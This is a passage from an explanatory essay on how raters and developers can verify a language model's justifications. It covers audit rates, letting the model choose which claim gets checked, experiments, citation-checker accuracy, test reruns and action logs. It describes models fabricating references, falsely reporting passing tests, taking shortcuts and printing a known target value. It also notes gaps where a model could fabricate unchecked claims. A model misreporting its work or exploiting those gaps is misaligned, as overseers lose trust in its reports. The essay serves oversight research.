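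They compare inspections that reveal the truth with inspections that reveal only that a claim was false. The second kind is less informative but better for the receiver. If an inspection reveals the truth, a sender who exaggerated gets what an honest claim would have earned, so exaggerating carries no risk. If the receiver learns only that the sender lied, she assumes the worst, so senders with middling news prefer not to exaggerate. As with the first kind of inspection, a rater who corrects the clerk's £108 to £72, and then rates the answer as if the model had written £72, gives the model no reason to avoid the error.

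### Committing to an audit rate

If the rater can commit to checking just over a quarter of the evidence, the model stops fabricating and she approves every right answer. She then earns about 0.475 per answer after deducting the time spent on checks, compared with 0.39 without commitment. Heavier penalties now help her too, because L = 9 would let her check fewer items and earn 0.49. But once the model has stopped fabricating, every check wastes her time, so she will always be tempted to skip the next one.

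*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies agreements of this kind between people whose incomes are private unless somebody pays to verify them. They decide in advance when verification will happen and keep to that decision. This helps to explain why simple debt is so common. A lender needs to inspect the borrower's accounts only when the borrower claims to be unable to make the fixed repayment. Similarly, a rater doesn't need to check an answer presented as having no source, because only claims to have evidence win approval.

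A developer can keep to an audit rate more easily than an individual rater can. It can use a program to draw items at random, and it can pay raters separately for each check. It can also mix in references it knows are fake, which gives raters something to find and shows how many they miss.

### Who should choose the claim to check

Random checks are good for deterrence, but a rater who can make only one check may learn more if the model helps to choose it. In Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein's 2004 model, as Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023) describe it in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, a sender makes several claims, and the receiver checks one before she accepts or rejects. Glazer and Rubinstein found the best rule the receiver could commit to, and showed that she can do equally well in an equilibrium without commitment. Unlike the rater in the audit example, she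 has no reason to skip her one check, because it is free. In 2006 they showed that she can also do equally well if the sender chooses which fact to show her.

Ball and Gao ask when the sender gains by guiding the check. Suppose a justification makes three claims, each independently true with probability 1/2. The rater's payoff is the number of true claims minus 1.25 if she approves and zero if she rejects. On average 1.5 claims are true, so without checks she would approve everything, for an average payoff of 0.25.

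If she checks one claim at random and it is true, she expects two true claims in all and approves. If it is false, she expects only one and rejects. She approves half of all answers and earns 0.5 × (2 − 1.25) = 0.375.

If the model chooses which claim she checks, it will point to a true one if it has one, because a false one would get the answer rejected. The claim she checks is then false only when all three are false, so approval rises to 7/8. She earns 1.5 − 1.25 × 7/8 = 0.406, slightly more than with a random check. She accepts some answers with only one true claim, but she no longer rejects good answers by happening to check their one false claim.

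| How the rater checks | Answers approved | Rater's earnings per answer |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 0.25 |
| One claim at random | 50% | 0.375 |
| The claim that the model calls its best | 87.5% | 0.406 |
| One of the two that the model calls its best | 68.75% | 0.453 |
| All three claims | 50% | 0.5 |

The rater does better still if the model names its best two claims and she checks one at random. An answer with only one true claim then passes half the time, while an answer with two or three always passes. The model gets fewer approvals than when it names a single claim, but more than with a random check.

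Without a check, the model's message could not have changed an accept-or-reject decision. Here the message matters because it directs the check, and both the model and the rater do better when the check avoids the one false claim in a good answer. But their interests only partly align. If approval required 1.5 true claims on average, the rater would learn more by checking a claim the model had not recommended, so naming a single best claim would no longer work. Naming two would work up to a requirement of 5/3. Ball and Gao prove that above 5/3 the model cannot gain from guiding the check.

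If the rater always checks what the model points to, the model can fabricate everything else without risk. She could prevent this by adding a random check with a penalty for fabrication. The three-claim setup also assumes that the claims matter equally and that the rater knows what they are. Without those assumptions, the clerk's model could safely point to clause 9 and never mention clause 14.

### The Nottingham experiments

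In an experiment with 540 students at the University of Nottingham, Burdea and colleagues tested whether the sender or the receiver should control the check. In each of 30 rounds, a sender saw two cards numbered from 1 to 9 and told a receiver what they were, truthfully or not. A hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11 in some sessions and at least 9 in others. The sender earned a point whenever the receiver accepted the hand. The receiver earned a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one.

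| Who chose the card that the receiver saw | Receiver's average, target 11 | Receiver's average, target 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no card shown) | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Receiver | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Sender | 0.77 | 0.83 |

Seeing one card helped receivers a great deal, but choosing the card themselves made no significant difference. This agrees with Glazer and Rubinstein's theory. In its best equilibrium with a target of 11, the receiver accepts exactly the hands with a 7 or higher, and her payoff is 0.81 whoever chooses the card.

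The two arrangements led to similar earnings in different ways. With a target of 11, when senders chose which card to show, those who claimed a good hand showed their higher card 96 per cent of the time. When receivers chose, they checked the higher claim only 65 per cent of the time, apparently because they were trying to catch liars. They found a false claim in 30 per cent of their checks, compared with less than 4 per cent when senders chose. But they accepted many hands after seeing a low card that matched the claim, and some of these hands were bad.

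Senders with a bad hand and one high card usually told the truth about the high card and inflated the other. With a 9 and a 1, for example, a sender could claim a 9 and a 2, and checking the 9 would not expose the lie. Receivers would still have done well to check the higher claimed card and accept only if it matched the claim and was at least 7. Against the senders they faced, receivers using this rule would have earned 0.848, close to the best possible 0.853. They would have earned 0.792 by checking a card at random and accepting whenever the claimed hand was good and the checked card matched the claim.

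Checks had little effect on honesty. With a target of 11, senders reported 12 per cent of bad hands truthfully when no card was shown, 19 per cent when receivers chose the card and 20 per cent when senders chose it, and these differences were not significant. One would expect this from the deterrence argument, because a sender caught lying earned zero, the same as one who admitted to a bad hand and was rejected.

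The result only weakly supports letting a language model choose its own evidence, because the senders could not forge a card and the receivers knew that there were exactly two. Burdea and colleagues warn that giving up control may hurt receivers when the claims and evidence are more complex.

### Automatic citation checkers

Automation could make checks take so little effort that nobody is tempted to skip them. For references, this depends on how many fakes a program catches and how many genuine references it wrongly flags. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured both on 2,526 bibliography entries. Some were genuine, and the rest each had one of 14 kinds of fault, from an invented paper to a real title with the wrong authors.

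The first two columns of figures below are their main results, from a public development set of 1,119 entries. The last two apply Bayes' rule, assuming that either 2 or 35 per cent of references are faulty. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger consider 2 per cent realistic for papers submitted to a conference. Topaz and colleagues found a rate of about 35 per cent when models released in 2026 wrote references from memory.

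| Checker | Faulty entries caught | Genuine entries flagged | Correct flags if 2% are faulty | Correct flags if 35% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% | 75% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% | 52% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% | 52% |
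| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% | 94% |

At a conference, most flags from any of these checkers would be false alarms, but for references written from memory, most flags from the better checkers would be right, although the fakes among them may differ from those in the test. The researchers developed the program bibtex-updater alongside the test, so they treat the last row as an upper limit.

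With access to databases, GPT-5.1 caught more faults, but it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, even though each database lacks many real papers. It had more trouble with recent papers. In a separate test with papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1 without database access flagged 75.9 per cent of the genuine papers. A developer that used it as a checker in training would teach models to avoid citing recent research.

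False alarms matter more when the penalty is automatic. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked ten genuine references and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one 83 per cent of the time, so an automatic penalty would usually punish a model for fabrication when all ten of its citations were real. A person therefore has to confirm each flag before the penalty applies. The machine-learning conference ICLR did this in 2026. According to Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, the conference screened submissions automatically, rejected papers with confirmed fabrications and reported a significant rate of false alarms.

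Checking flagged references is slow. The program that Xu and colleagues built flagged 2,530 references, and 16 research assistants needed about a month to review them. Only 739 were invalid, while 1,301 were valid and 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources.

Xu and colleagues also asked 13 language models, mostly from 2025, to judge 100 references from their audit, half of them valid. Even with online search enabled, the models were right only 38 per cent of the time on average, while guessing would have scored 50. The best, ERNIE, scored 56 per cent by calling nearly everything invalid, including 44 of the 50 valid references. Such low scores may partly reflect how misleading the chosen references were. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was tested in both studies, recognised only 20 of these 50 valid references but wrongly flagged only 5 per cent of the genuine entries in *HALLMARK*.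 The two studies used different references, and most of the faulty ones in *HALLMARK* were real entries that the researchers had altered. The results suggest that a developer should test a checker on the kind of references its raters see.

Neither study tested whether a source supports the claim it is cited for, so even with a perfect checker of this kind, the rater would still have to judge that.

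### Checks before the rater sees the answer

Test results are easier to check automatically. The software that shows answers to raters can first run the model's program and tests in a clean environment, then display its own result instead of the one the model reported. Nobody has to decide how many test reports to check, because the software can rerun the tests behind every report. The model then gains nothing by writing "all 20 passed" about tests that fail or do not exist.

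A rerun can still mislead, because a correct program may fail if the clean environment lacks a file or the test is badly written. A developer who treats every discrepancy as a lie will penalize some honest reports, so discrepancies need human review too.

The software can also compare the model's account of its work with a log that the model cannot edit. This works for claims such as "I opened page 112" or "I searched for later judgments". It would have exposed the shortcuts in Shin's experiments, but not GPT-5.6 Sol's script that printed a known target value, because that script did run.

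If Hartley's book is real and supports the claim, the clerk's justification could pass all these checks, and somebody would have to read the whole contract to find the mistake. Some other claims can't be checked even that way. The log can show that the model opened the contract twice, but not that it read it "carefully", and no record of its actions proves that it reached the answer by the reasoning it gives.

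### Whether checks favour what is easy to check

If a developer rewarded only the claims it could check, models might fill their justifications with those claims and leave out more important ones. GopherCite had a problem of this kind, because it had to quote a page and often found nothing to quote when denying a popular falsehood.

The sentence "I read the whole contract and found no clause that changes when interest starts" would help the clerk more than the quotation of clause 9, but a text search cannot confirm it. Suppose that one justification in ten contains this sentence at first, in place of a quotation that would have earned one point of reward. Under the training formula with β = 1, that share falls to 4 per cent. After training, the justifications would contain more verified facts but be less useful.

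Rewarding the sentence unchecked would not solve the problem, since the model could write it without having read the contract. The developer could instead audit it occasionally. Let the sentence earn 1 unless a lawyer reads the contract and finds it false, in which case the model gets −19. If lawyers read 15 per cent of the contracts, and the sentence is false with probability q, it earns

1 − 0.15 × 20 × q = 1 − 3q

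on average. The model then does best to include the sentence only if it is more than two-thirds likely to be true, which is also the threshold at which the rater approves an answer. With a penalty of 3 in place of 19, lawyers would have to read 75 per cent of the contracts.

This method needs a model that can judge how likely it is to be right, and audits that can settle whether it is, although the audits can be expensive. When penalties are rare and large, the model gets few examples to learn from during training.

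Some vague claims may not be worth auditing. In the best equilibrium that Sadakane and Tam find when every level of quality is equally likely, senders with middling news make a vague but true claim, and the receiver never inspects it. The possible truths behind the claim are so close together that finding out which one holds isn't worth the effort. A rater who gives scores could similarly allow modest credit for "this probably applies, but I have not confirmed it" and keep her checks for precise claims that would earn much more. If she gave the cautious sentence no credit, the model would have an incentive to replace it with a confident claim that she might not check.
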